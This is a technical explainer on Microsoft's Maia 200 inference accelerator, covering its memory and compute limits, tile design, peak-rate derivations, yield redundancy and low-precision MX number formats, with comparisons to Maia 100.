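# Microsoft's Maia 200 chip: architecture and specifications

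## What an inference chip does

Maia 200 is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the repetitive arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Microsoft designed it to run these models in the data centres of Azure, its cloud computing business, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Microsoft announced the chip, its second in-house accelerator, on 26 January 2026. Scott Guthrie, the head of the cloud business, reported in the announcement, *Maia 200*, that the chip was already in place at a site near Des Moines, Iowa, and that Phoenix, Arizona, would follow. Borkar and Dighe (2026) presented its successor, Maia 300, on 12 October in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*.

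### One request, from prompt to answer

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. In its press notice on the chip, Microsoft (2026) describes it as "the production deployment of AI models in applications". Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. A language model takes in text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word, and produces its answer one token at a time.

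When a user pastes a long contract into a chat assistant and asks for a summary, the model receives the contract, the question and the operator's standing instructions together. Such a prompt can run to tens of thousands of tokens (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, *Maia 200*, 2026). The chip processes it in a phase called prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can work on all its tokens in parallel, and each block of weights it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens at once. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

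In every layer of the network, a step called attention relates each token to the tokens before it. To do this, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to a later one, and a value, which is the information the token contributes. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of computing them again.

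Xu and colleagues work out its size for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 28 layers. Each layer has 4 key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention step), each head keeps 128 numbers per token, and each number takes 2 bytes. Counting keys and values, that makes

2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes per token.

After 16,384 tokens the cache has grown to 939.5 MB. (The authors print the unit as MiB, which is about 5% larger, but their own multiplication gives MB.)

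Everything after the first token is decode. The model takes the token it has just produced as input and computes the next one, so it has to produce them in sequence. Each step does little arithmetic but reads a lot of data. Qwen 2.5 7B uses all 14.14 GB of its weights for every token, so with the cache above, the chip reads about 15 GB each time it produces a few letters of text. Xu and colleagues give typical service targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each later one.

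Operators reduce the amount of data read per token by batching, which means running several users' requests through the model in the same pass. The chip then fetches the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch, but the gain is limited because it still has to read a separate KV cache for each user. In the Qwen example, serving one user requires reading about 15.1 GB per token. With 15 such users, the caches together are as large as the weights, and the amount read per token falls to 1.9 GB. With 60 users it is 1.2 GB. No batch size can bring it below 0.94 GB, the size of one user's cache. The batch may reach other limits long before that point, because the caches must fit in the accelerator's memory and a larger batch can take longer per step than the service target allows.

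### Two limits on speed

A chip can run a model only as fast as its arithmetic units can calculate and its memory can deliver the numbers. Engineers measure the arithmetic limit in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and the memory limit, called bandwidth, in bytes per second. Which limit the chip reaches first depends on the arithmetic intensity of the work, which is the number of operations performed for each byte read from or written to memory.

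In a hypothetical example, a chip with a peak of 100 teraflop/s (100 trillion operations per second) and a memory bandwidth of 1 TB/s runs a model with 10 billion one-byte weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 20 billion operations. The example excludes the KV cache. The chip reads from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower activity limits the speed.

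| Work | Operations per byte | Time to read the weights | Time to calculate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step, 1 user | 2 | 10 ms | 0.2 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode step, 50 users | 100 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode step, 200 users | 400 | 10 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 4,000 | 10 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

When the chip generates tokens for one user, its arithmetic units are idle 98% of the time. Up to 50 users, adding requests does not slow the others. Beyond that, total tokens per second stop rising and each user waits longer. Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, by a wide margin, even for a single request.

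The general rule is the roofline:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a line that rises and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. It turns flat at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, here 100 operations per byte. Work to the right of the ridge point is compute-bound, while work to the left is memory-bound and does not run faster on a faster arithmetic unit.

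Xu and colleagues put Maia 200's ridge at 674 operations per byte in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and at 169 in BF16, a 16-bit one. With one-byte weights, and again ignoring the caches, a decode batch would need about 337 users to reach the FP8 ridge. The caches make the ridge harder to reach, because batching does not raise the intensity of attention. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 28 query heads share 4 key-value heads, so the chip uses each stored number seven times per new token. That comes to 14 operations for 2 bytes, or 7 per byte, regardless of the number of users. Long conversations therefore keep decode on the memory side of the roofline, and Xu and colleagues name KV cache reads as the reason decode is often short of bandwidth.

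Because prefill and decode need such different things from the hardware, an operator can also run them on separate machines, with the prefill machines set up for arithmetic and the decode machines for bandwidth. The KV cache then has to move from the prefill machine to the decode machine, so performance also depends on the network. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) describes Maia 300 as making that transfer within a single Ethernet network.

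### Memory, heat and links between chips

The bandwidth in a roofline is usually that of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. SRAM is faster and sits on the processor die, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip has room for little of it. Maia 200 has roughly 800 times as much HBM as SRAM. Even the small Qwen model does not fit in the SRAM, so programmers use the SRAM for data that the chip will soon need again. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication that keeps its partial results there. Fewer bytes then go to and from HBM, so the arithmetic intensity rises and the same work moves to the right along the roofline.

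Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must remove. It limits the performance the chip can sustain and, in a data centre with a fixed power supply, helps determine how many chips the operator can install.

Large models do not fit on one accelerator. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, more than twice the HBM of a Maia 200, before any user's cache. Operators therefore divide the model among many chips, which must exchange partial results again and again while they compute each token. The fast links for this traffic form the scale-up network. (A scale-out network, by contrast, connects such groups to one another and is usually slower.)

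### Maia 100, the predecessor

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. *Microsoft Infrastructure* (Patel and Xie, 2023) covered it on 15 November and put the company's data-centre budget at more than $50 billion a year. Detailed figures followed the next summer at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies present new processors. *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024) described a die of about 820 square millimetres with about 105 billion transistors, made by TSMC in its 5-nanometre process. The die had 64 tiles, small blocks of compute and memory, in 16 clusters of four. The chip also had 64 GB of HBM2E beside the die, with a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s.

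HBM2E was an old generation of memory by then. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) pointed out that using it meant Microsoft did not have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for the newest supply. However, it left Maia 100 with low memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. The chip had a peak of 0.8 petaflop/s in BF16 and a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s, which put the ridge of its roofline at about 440 operations per byte, more than two and a half times the figure for Maia 200 in the same format. Decode on Maia 100 therefore needed much larger batches to keep the arithmetic units busy. Its roughly 500 MB of on-die SRAM, more than Maia 200 has, could make up for some of this.

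Besides BF16, the chip also calculated in its own 9-bit format, at 1.5 quadrillion operations per second, and 6-bit format, at 3 quadrillion. It could store data in 4 bits. Microsoft called the chip the first implementation of the Microscaling (MX) format, an open standard in which a group of low-bit numbers shares one scaling factor. Microsoft had developed the standard with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

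Maia 100 chips were linked by Ethernet, the usual standard for data-centre networks, with a custom protocol on top. Each chip had twelve 400-gigabit ports, 600 GB/s in all, and nine of them connected it to other Maia chips in the same server. Xu and Ramakrishnan reported that the engineers had designed the chip for a TDP of 700 W, but that Microsoft provisioned only 500 W for it. A liquid-filled "sidekick" cabinet next to the rack provided cooling, which let Microsoft put the machines into existing buildings.

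Maia 100 was meant for large AI workloads in general and OpenAI's production models in particular. Dighe and Levin call Maia 200 Microsoft's first platform "optimized specifically for AI inference". Outside customers had little chance to judge Maia 100. In *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, Azure's technology chief, Russinovich, included a slide of the accelerators on Azure that marked the Nvidia and AMD chips as available or coming soon, and Maia 100 as "Internal".

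### The published evidence on Maia 200

Microsoft staff wrote all the main technical documents on Maia 200. The documents came out in stages over 2026 and support different kinds of conclusions.

The announcement and Dighe and Levin's architecture post, both dated 26 January, list the chip's peak specifications. Readers can check these figures against one another and use them to calculate ridge points and ratios. Peak figures are upper limits, and they do not show how close a real model comes to them. Microsoft also claims in both posts that the chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in its fleet. Neither post names that hardware or the workload, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the number.

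Microsoft presented the chip in February at ISSCC, the International Solid-State Circuits Conference. *Join Microsoft as we share more on Maia 200* (Whalen, 2026) gives the paper's title as "Maia: A Reticle-Scale AI Accelerator" and its release date to attendees as 13 February. The reticle is the mask in a lithography machine, and its size sets the largest die the machine can print in one exposure. *ISSCC 2026* (2026), an unofficial index of the conference, lists seven authors, with Sherry Xu first. A paper of this kind is better evidence of how engineers built and powered the chip than of what a chatbot's answer costs.

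The long paper by Xu, Heddes and fifteen colleagues followed in August, together with a talk at that year's Hot Chips. It describes the design, explains the main choices, and reports laboratory measurements: 6,143 matrix multiplications of different sizes, a communication test on eight chips, and a complete run of Qwen 2.5 7B. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the talk live and includes slides with further benchmarks. Tests like these can show what share of its theoretical speed the chip reaches on a known task. They are weaker evidence of how it ranks against rivals, because the paper says the chip outperforms comparable GPUs (graphics processors, the usual AI accelerators) but deliberately gives no direct comparison.

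Xu and colleagues describe hardware that supports the open MX standard. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* says the chip abandons "proprietary MX data formats", which could give the impression that it doesn't use MX at all. Second-hand summaries need to be checked against Xu and colleagues' paper.

Reports on deployed chips could show how Maia 200 performs under real traffic and what it costs to run, which laboratory tests cannot show, but so far there is little detail. Xu and colleagues state that the chip is in production and cite "internal data" for savings in cost and energy, but do not publish it. Microsoft's spending plans are more indirect evidence. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026), the company may install more than a million Maia 300s in 2027, and InfoQ reports that the Maia family is to become the primary inference system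 for Microsoft's own products. Microsoft would be unlikely to plan on that scale if Maia 200 had gone badly, but the orders are for a different chip.

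## Published specifications and how the peak figures arise

Microsoft published most of Maia 200's specifications on launch day, and Xu and colleagues used the same figures in August. The table gives peak rates in teraflop/s. FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format.

| Specification | Maia 200 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 3 nm (N3P) |
| Transistors | over 140 billion, on one die |
| Die size | at most 26 × 33 mm (858 mm²); reports differ |
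| Peak rate in FP4 | 10,145 teraflop/s |
| Peak rate in FP8 | 5,072 teraflop/s |
| Peak rate in BF16 | 1,268 teraflop/s |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB of HBM3e, in six stacks |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s |
| SRAM on the die | 272 MB |
| Scale-up network | 1.4 TB/s in each direction |
| Thermal design power | 750 W |

Guthrie's announcement rounds the peaks to "over 10" and "over 5" petaflops. The exact values are in a Microsoft comparison table that the German news site heise online reprinted in *Microsoft Azure*. The table also lists an "estimated" TDP of 880 W. The announcement and the August paper both give 750 W for the system-on-chip, so the higher figure may include other parts.

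Signal65's *Azure Maia 200* (2026) labels the FP4 figure a dense rate. Chip makers often also quote a higher rate for sparse matrices, which assumes the hardware can skip a fixed share of multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Microsoft's figure does not assume any such skipping, as the calculation below confirms.

### Process, die and transistors

"3 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement. Maia 200 uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process in which neighbouring transistor gates are 48 or 54 nm apart, depending on the layout the designers choose. *ISSCC 2026*, a conference roundup by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports these distances. A newer generation lets designers fit more transistors on each square millimetre, and each transistor needs less energy to switch.

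A lithography machine projects a reduced image of the reticle onto the silicon wafer, and each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so a single die cannot exceed 858 mm². Xu and colleagues call Maia 200 "near reticle-sized" and give 26x33 mm in brackets. ServeTheHome, reporting live from Hot Chips, gave 820 mm², which is less than 5% below the limit. Maia 100 is also 820 mm², so the figure could be a mistake, or Microsoft may have kept the same area.

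Maia 200's transistor density is 27% to 33% higher than Maia 100's, depending on the new chip's die size. Maia 200 has 140 billion transistors, which is 163 million per square millimetre if the die measures 858 mm² and 171 million if it measures 820 mm². Maia 100 had 105 billion on about 820 mm², or 128 million per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU* reports the Maia 100 transistor count, which Microsoft provided.

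Logic accounts for practically all of that gain. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. According to SemiAnalysis, the high-density memory cell in N3E, a sister version of N3P, is no denser than the one in TSMC's 5 nm process. Maia 100's roughly 500 MB of SRAM would have taken up about as much silicon on the new die as on the old one, but Microsoft cut it to 272 MB. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so the memory cells held about 24 billion transistors on Maia 100 and hold about 13 billion on Maia 200. The number of transistors left for everything else rose 57%, from 81 billion to 127 billion.

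The peak rates suggest that Microsoft focused on improving low-precision performance. Maia 200's peak BF16 rate is only 1.6 times that of Maia 100. Its peak FP8 rate is 3.4 times Maia 100's rate in a 9-bit format, the closest that chip had to FP8.

A designer who needs more silicon than one exposure allows has to join several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package. FundaAI (2026), a technology newsletter, found chiplets in virtually every technical track of the 2026 ISSCC. SemiAnalysis calls Maia 200 "the last holdout of reticle-scale monolithic designs" among the major accelerators. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since moved to multiple chiplets too. A single die saves the area, energy and delay of links between chiplets, but one defect can spoil a very large piece of silicon.

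### From one tile to 10,145 teraflop/s

Matrix multiplication consists of multiply-accumulate operations, or MACs: the hardware multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count each MAC as two floating-point operations. In one clock cycle, the tensor unit of a Maia 200 tile (the part that multiplies matrices) combines a 32 × 64 block of FP4 numbers with a second block of the same size and produces a 32 × 32 block of results. Each result is the sum of 64 products, so the unit performs 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 MACs per cycle. The peak of the whole chip is then

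peak = tiles × MACs per tile per cycle × 2 × clock frequency.

At 2 GHz, or 2 billion cycles per second, one tile reaches 65,536 × 2 × 2 billion = 262 teraflop/s. The chip has four clusters of nine or ten tiles. With nine in each, the 36 tiles reach 9,437 teraflop/s, 7% short of the published peak.

Xu and colleagues do not state the clock frequency behind the published peak, but the formula can be solved for it:

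10,145 trillion ÷ (36 × 65,536 × 2) = 2.15 billion cycles per second.

The result is 2.15 GHz to the precision of the published figure, but it is still an inference. Microsoft's ISSCC paper might confirm it, but SemiAnalysis, which describes the paper as closer to a white paper than a research paper, includes no clock frequency in its account.

A configuration of 36 tiles at 2.15 GHz is plausible because the frequency is a round number and Microsoft's engineers ran their benchmarks with nine tiles per cluster. However, 40 tiles at 1.935 GHz would also give 10,145 teraflop/s. Tile counts in between would require less round frequencies, such as 2.037 GHz for 38 tiles.

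The peak figures for the other formats follow from the number of MACs. The inner dimension of the two blocks falls from 64 to 32 in FP8 and to 8 in BF16.

| Format | MACs per tile per cycle | 36 tiles at 2 GHz | 36 tiles at 2.15 GHz | Published peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 65,536 | 9,437 | 10,145 | 10,145 |
| FP8 | 32,768 | 4,719 | 5,072 | 5,072 |
| BF16 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 1,268 | 1,268 |

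The last two rows confirm the MAC counts but are not further evidence for a 2.15 GHz clock. FP4 runs at twice the FP8 rate and eight times the BF16 rate at any clock frequency, so if 2.15 GHz fits one row, it fits all three.

The laboratory results from Xu and colleagues measure efficiency against the lower peaks in the 2 GHz column, so a benchmark that reached 100% of peak at 2 GHz would reach 93% of the published figure. Their paper lists the FP8 peak at 2 GHz as 4,785 teraflop/s, slightly more than the formula gives. This looks like a misprint, since their ridge point of 674 operations per byte is 4,719 teraflop/s divided by 7 TB/s. The paper also lists the memory bandwidth once as 7 TB/s and once as 7 TiB/s, which would be 10% more, but only 7 TB/s fits that ridge point. At the published peaks, the ridge points rise to 725 in FP8 and 181 in BF16.

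A chip with 36 tiles must run at 2.12 GHz or faster to exceed the announced 10 petaflop/s, and not every chip in service will run that fast. Microsoft can set the cluster clocks separately from the memory clocks, and Xu and colleagues explain that it can give chips used for prefill a high compute clock and chips used for decode a lower one.

Dividing the FP4 peak by the TDP gives 13.5 teraflop/s per watt. Xu and colleagues give 13.3, which corresponds to a round 10 petaflop/s. SemiAnalysis calls Microsoft's figures per watt and per square millimetre "dubious" without giving a reason. One possible reason is that the per-watt figure assumes the chip can keep every tensor unit busy at about 2.15 GHz while staying within 750 W. Microsoft has published no power measurement at that speed, and Xu and colleagues describe the 2 GHz of their benchmarks as "unthrottled", which suggests that the chip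 has to slow down under some conditions. The per-area figure, about 12 teraflop/s per square millimetre, is easier to defend as a description of the design because it depends only on the peak and the die size.

### Spare tiles

Each cluster probably has ten tiles on the silicon, one of which Microsoft switches off. That would explain why the count is given as "nine or ten" even though a finished chip has the same layout on every wafer. Xu and colleagues write of "9 Tiles per cluster enabled", and Dighe and Levin say that the design has redundant tiles and SRAM to improve yield, the share of manufactured dies that the company can use. The SRAM figures are weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis attributes 80 MB of the total to the tiles, which is exactly 2 MB each for 40 tiles, but Xu and colleagues report 3 MiB of operand memory in every tile.

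Redundancy greatly improves the yield of a die this large. Neither Microsoft nor TSMC has published defect rates for Maia 200, so the rate in this example is invented. Suppose the process leaves on average one fatal defect per 1,000 mm² of silicon, at random places. In the simplest model, the chance that an area *A* has no defect is e^(−*AD*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. For the full 858 mm² die, that chance is 42%, so without redundancy Microsoft would have to throw away more than half of its dies.

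A single tile is free of defects with a probability *p* of 99%. A cluster that needs nine good tiles out of ten is usable with probability

*p*^10 + 10 × *p*^9 × (1 − *p*) = 99.6%,

where the first term covers clusters with ten good tiles and the second covers clusters with exactly one bad tile. All four clusters pass in 98% of dies. The remaining 458 mm² of the die still has to be free of defects, and the chance of that is 63%. Together this makes 62% usable dies, up from 42%, and spare SRAM would raise the share further.

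Keeping a tenth of the tiles as spares lowers the chip's peak speed. With all 40 tiles switched on at 2.15 GHz, the peak would be 11,272 teraflop/s. In the example, two-thirds of dies have 40 good tiles, so Microsoft would be switching off working tiles on most chips. Doing so gives every chip the same speed and lets software treat them all alike. Dighe and Levin note that the redundancy preserves the chip's programming model.

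### Early estimates from outside

In the first months after the launch, analysts had the peak figures and a description of a tile's parts, but did not know how many tiles the chip had or how many MACs each performed per cycle. NAND Research estimated that Maia 200 had 96 tiles (which it called cores), 88 of them usable, running at 3.1 GHz on an 836 mm² die with 144 billion transistors.

The estimates of transistor count and die area have held up well. Microsoft had said the chip had "over 140 billion" transistors, and a die close to the reticle limit cannot be far from 836 mm². The estimated share of usable cores, 92%, is also close to the 90% expected if nine out of ten tiles are usable. But the August paper showed at most 40 tiles, less than half the estimate, and reported benchmarks at 2 GHz.

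NAND Research lists Maia 200's core count and clock as 50% and 8% higher than Maia 100's, but the 2.86 GHz it uses for Maia 100 may be an estimate. Xu and Ramakrishnan's Maia 100 slides give no clock frequency and describe the tensor unit as "16xRx16" without a value for R. If R is 32, each tile performs 8,192 MACs per cycle, and the 64 tiles need a 2.86 GHz clock to reach 3 quadrillion 6-bit operations per second. Estimating Maia 100's clock this way would be reasonable, but Maia 200 has fewer and much larger tiles, whereas NAND Research's figures are based on more tiles of a similar kind.

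The published peak could not expose the error, because it is a product of three unknown quantities. All of these designs have the same FP4 peak:

| Design | Tiles in use | MACs per tile per cycle | Clock | FP4 peak (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the August paper | 36 | 65,536 | 2.15 GHz | 10,145 |
| The same tiles, none switched off | 40 | 65,536 | 1.935 GHz | 10,145 |
| NAND Research's usable cores and clock | 88 | 18,594 | 3.1 GHz | 10,145 |
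| Hypothetical chip with small tiles | 96 | 16,384 | 3.225 GHz | 10,145 |

The third row might look suspicious, since 18,594 is an awkward size for a matrix unit and designers usually choose powers of two. But the fourth row keeps all 96 cores, has a unit of a more conventional size, a quarter of the real one, and needs a clock only 4% faster than the estimate. The peak alone gives no reason to reject it. The FP8 and BF16 peaks don't help either, because the number of tiles and the clock cancel out of the ratios. Rejecting it required a separate fact about one of the three quantities, and Xu and colleagues provided one when they published the MACs per tile.

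NAND Research also mistakenly placed the BF16 peak in the vector units, the more flexible processors beside the tensor units. The August figures rule this out, because a vector processor reaches 3.07 teraflop/s at 2 GHz, so 36 of them reach about 110, less than a tenth of the published BF16 rate. The mistake was easy to make in January, when Dighe and Levin listed FP8, FP6 and FP4 for the tensor unit and mentioned BF16 only for the vector processor.

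The wrong core count affected NAND Research's advice to buyers. It warned that Maia 200 had little SRAM per core, which could slow some workloads. With 96 cores, the chip would have 2.8 MB per core, compared with 7.8 MB on Maia 100, but it has 36 tiles with 7.6 MB each. The warning is still reasonable because each tile now does far more arithmetic. Maia 100 had about 330 MB of SRAM for each quadrillion 9-bit operations per second, while Maia 200 has 54 MB for each petaflop/s in FP8.

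## Design documents: the compute tile and its number formats

Each Maia 200 tile has its own processors, memory and control program, so it can do its share of a matrix multiplication with little help from the rest of the chip. The tiles are fastest with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 15 different values. How useful that speed is depends on how well a language model works with such coarse numbers.

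### The parts of a tile

The tile tensor unit (TTU) does most of the arithmetic. It performs a fixed set of operations, namely matrix multiplication and convolution. Convolution, which is common in image models, slides a small grid of weights across the data. The tile vector processor (TVP) is much slower but more flexible. Programmers can write C or C++ code for it, and it applies each instruction to many numbers at once.

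The TTU takes its two inputs from 3 MiB of dedicated SRAM, but it can also read one of them from the tile's general SRAM (TSRAM), which the TVP uses. ServeTheHome's Hot Chips coverage calls the tile's memory an "L1 cache". The term fits only loosely, because software decides where all the data go on Maia, whereas hardware chooses what a cache holds.

A DMA engine copies data into and out of the tile while the TTU and TVP calculate. The engine contains a Reshaper, which can convert numbers to another format or transpose a matrix during the copy. Synchronisation engines signal when data are ready for the next unit. The tile control processor (TCP) runs the program that queues work for the other units, usually slightly ahead of time.

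### One FP4 multiplication

Software first cuts large matrices into blocks that fit the TTU. Suppose a layer multiplies activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for the current tokens, by weights. The DMA engine loads one block with 64 activations for each of 32 tokens, and another with 64 weights for each of 32 outputs. At 4 bits per number, each block takes up 1,024 bytes.

In one clock cycle, the TTU multiplies the two blocks and produces 32 × 32 sums of 64 products each. Real matrices have much longer rows, with 3,584 numbers in most layers of the Qwen model that Xu and colleagues ran. For those layers, the TTU performs the multiplication 56 times, adding each new set of 1,024 sums to the previous ones. This takes 28 nanoseconds at 2 GHz.

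The running totals need more precision than the inputs, since FP4 has no value above 6. The TTU keeps them in FP32 or a 16-bit format such as BF16. BF16 totals take half the space of FP32 totals but have only eight significant binary digits. Once a total is more than 512 times as large as the next amount, adding that amount in BF16 changes nothing. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, so this rarely happens.

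The dedicated SRAM gives the DMA engine time to fetch more data. Even if the TTU read two new blocks and wrote a 16-bit result every cycle, it would use 4 KiB per cycle, so 3 MiB would last 768 cycles. Xu and colleagues give the figure as "more than 700".

In the table, each multiply-accumulate again counts as two operations.

| Format | Input block | Bytes per block | Operations per cycle | Teraflop/s per tile at 2 GHz |
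|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 32 × 64 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 262 |
| FP6 | 32 × 32 | 768 | 65,536 | 131 |
| FP8 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 131 |
| BF16 | 32 × 8 | 512 | 16,384 | 33 |

FP6 is no faster than FP8 because the TTU performs the same number of multiplications per cycle in both formats. But FP6's shorter numbers leave some of the circuitry unused, and the TTU gates those parts, which means it keeps them from switching. This saves energy because transistors use much of their energy when they switch. Xu and colleagues report "significant energy savings" for FP6 but give no figure.

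### Work for the vector processor

The TVP has 256 lanes for floating-point formats of up to 16 bits, 128 for FP32 and 512 for 8-bit integers. Each lane handles one number. At 2 GHz the TVP reaches 3.07 teraflop/s in the narrower floating-point formats and 1.54 in FP32. Both figures equal six operations per lane per cycle, which three multiply-add units in each lane would explain. An FP4 number takes up a whole lane, just as a BF16 number does, so the TVP is no faster in floating-point formats narrower than 16 bits, and in FP4 the TTU is 85 times as fast as the TVP.

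The TVP handles the steps between matrix multiplications, such as normalisation, which keeps activations within a suitable range, and the non-linear functions that follow many layers. These steps involve far fewer operations but often need more precision. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) kept these steps in BF16 or FP32 even when all matrix multiplications used narrow formats.

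Attention uses both units in turn. The TTU multiplies the new token's query by the stored keys, which gives a score for each earlier token. The TVP applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The TTU can then read those weights directly from TSRAM and multiply them by the stored values. Microsoft's Hot Chips slides show the software interleaving blocks of this work, so one unit can process one block while the other works on the next.

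In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The TTU computes a score for each expert, the TVP uses the scores to select experts, and the TCP starts the transfers that send the token's data to the selected experts. Since all three units are in the same tile, the TCP receives the result within a few cycles.

### How floating-point formats work

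A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select a point between that power and the next. In the name E4M3, the digits stand for four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which with the sign make eight. Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), in *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)*, define the value as

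value = (−1)^*S* × 2^(*E* − bias) × (1 + *M* / 2^*m*),

where *S*, *E* and *M* are the contents of the three fields and *m* is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that allows negative exponents, and for E4M3 it is 7. With *S* = 0, *E* = 9 and *M* = 2, the value is 2² × (1 + 2/8) = 5. If *E* is zero, the exponent becomes 1 − bias and the leading 1 in the brackets drops out, so the smallest numbers run down to zero in even steps.

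Maia 200 supports both standard versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 divides the interval between consecutive powers of two into eight steps and represents values up to 448. E5M2 uses four steps but represents values up to 57,344.

FP4 has room for very few values. In the E2M1 version they are

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6,

and the same numbers with a minus sign. Maia 200 also supports E1M2, in which the eight magnitudes are evenly spaced, like the whole numbers from 0 to 7. E1M2 is finer near its maximum but covers a smaller range: its largest value is 7 times its smallest non-zero one, compared with 12 times in E2M1.

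The mantissa also largely determines how much silicon a multiplier needs. Counting the leading 1, BF16 has eight significant bits, FP8 (E4M3) has four and FP4 (E2M1) has two. Binary long multiplication needs one single-bit product for each pair of bits, so the three formats need 64, 16 and 4 products. The drop from 64 to 16 matches the TTU's fourfold speed-up from BF16 to FP8. FP4 is only twice as fast as FP8, although by the same count it could be four times as fast. Data supply is a likely reason, because the FP4 and FP8 blocks are both 1,024 bytes and a faster FP4 mode would need wider connections to the SRAM.

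### A shared scale for each block

A model's weights can be far smaller than 0.5, and FP4 alone would round them to zero. The MX formats avoid this by storing one shared scale for every 32 numbers. The hardware multiplies each stored element by the scale to recover the number. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines the scale as an 8-bit power of two, between 2^−127 and 2^127. It allows only E2M1 for 4-bit elements, so Maia's E1M2 is outside the standard. Two of the specification's Microsoft authors, Tom Savell and Yuan Yu, also co-wrote the August paper on Maia 200.

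A group in MXFP4, the 4-bit MX format, takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 531 GB, including 31 GB for the scales.

Quantisation converts numbers to a coarser format. Under the standard MX rule, the scale is the largest power of two no greater than the block's largest magnitude, divided by 4, the largest power of two in E2M1. The software or hardware then divides every number by this scale and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value. In this made-up block of eight numbers, the largest magnitude is 1.90, so the power of two is 1 and the scale is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

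| Original | Divided by 0.25 | Stored in FP4 | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.055 |
| −0.31 | −1.24 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| 0.52 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| 1.10 | 4.40 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| −0.02 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.85 | 3.40 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| −1.90 | −7.60 | −6 | −1.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.01 |

The largest number has the worst error. Dividing it by the scale gives −7.6, which is outside FP4's range, so the conversion clips it to −6, reducing its magnitude by 21%. With a scale of 0.5, the number would become −3.8, round to −4 and come back as −2.00. The sum of squared errors would fall by almost four-fifths, although 0.07 would become zero. A scale between 0.25 and 0.5 would fit this block's largest number better, but the power-of-two rule does not allow one.

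Restricting scales to powers of two simplifies the hardware. When the TTU multiplies two groups, it can multiply their elements, add the products, and then apply both scales to the sum. Because the scales are powers of two, multiplying them together only requires adding their exponents. An FP8 row in the TTU has 32 numbers, exactly one MX group, and an FP4 row has two groups.

### Storage types and compute types

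Maia 200 can store numbers in one format and calculate with them in another. For example, the Reshaper can convert weights stored in HBM as FP4 to FP8 on their way to the TTU. It converts them as fast as the DMA engine moves the data, so the conversion takes no extra time. The conversion also loses no accuracy, because the FP8 format E4M3 can represent every value in the FP4 format E2M1.

The TTU can also multiply FP8 activations by FP4 weights. This combination makes sense because weights are fixed, so engineers can take hours to quantise them carefully before the model goes into service. Activations depend on the user's text, so the chip has to round them as it runs. Xu and colleagues list no separate speed for the mixed mode, but it probably runs at the FP8 speed, since a 32 × 32 block of FP8 activations already fills the 1,024 bytes that the TTU reads for each input.

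FP6 runs at the same speed as FP8 in the TTU, but it can be faster in decode because FP6 weights require 24% fewer bytes from HBM. Including its share of the scale, an FP6 number takes up 6.25 bits and an FP8 number 8.25.

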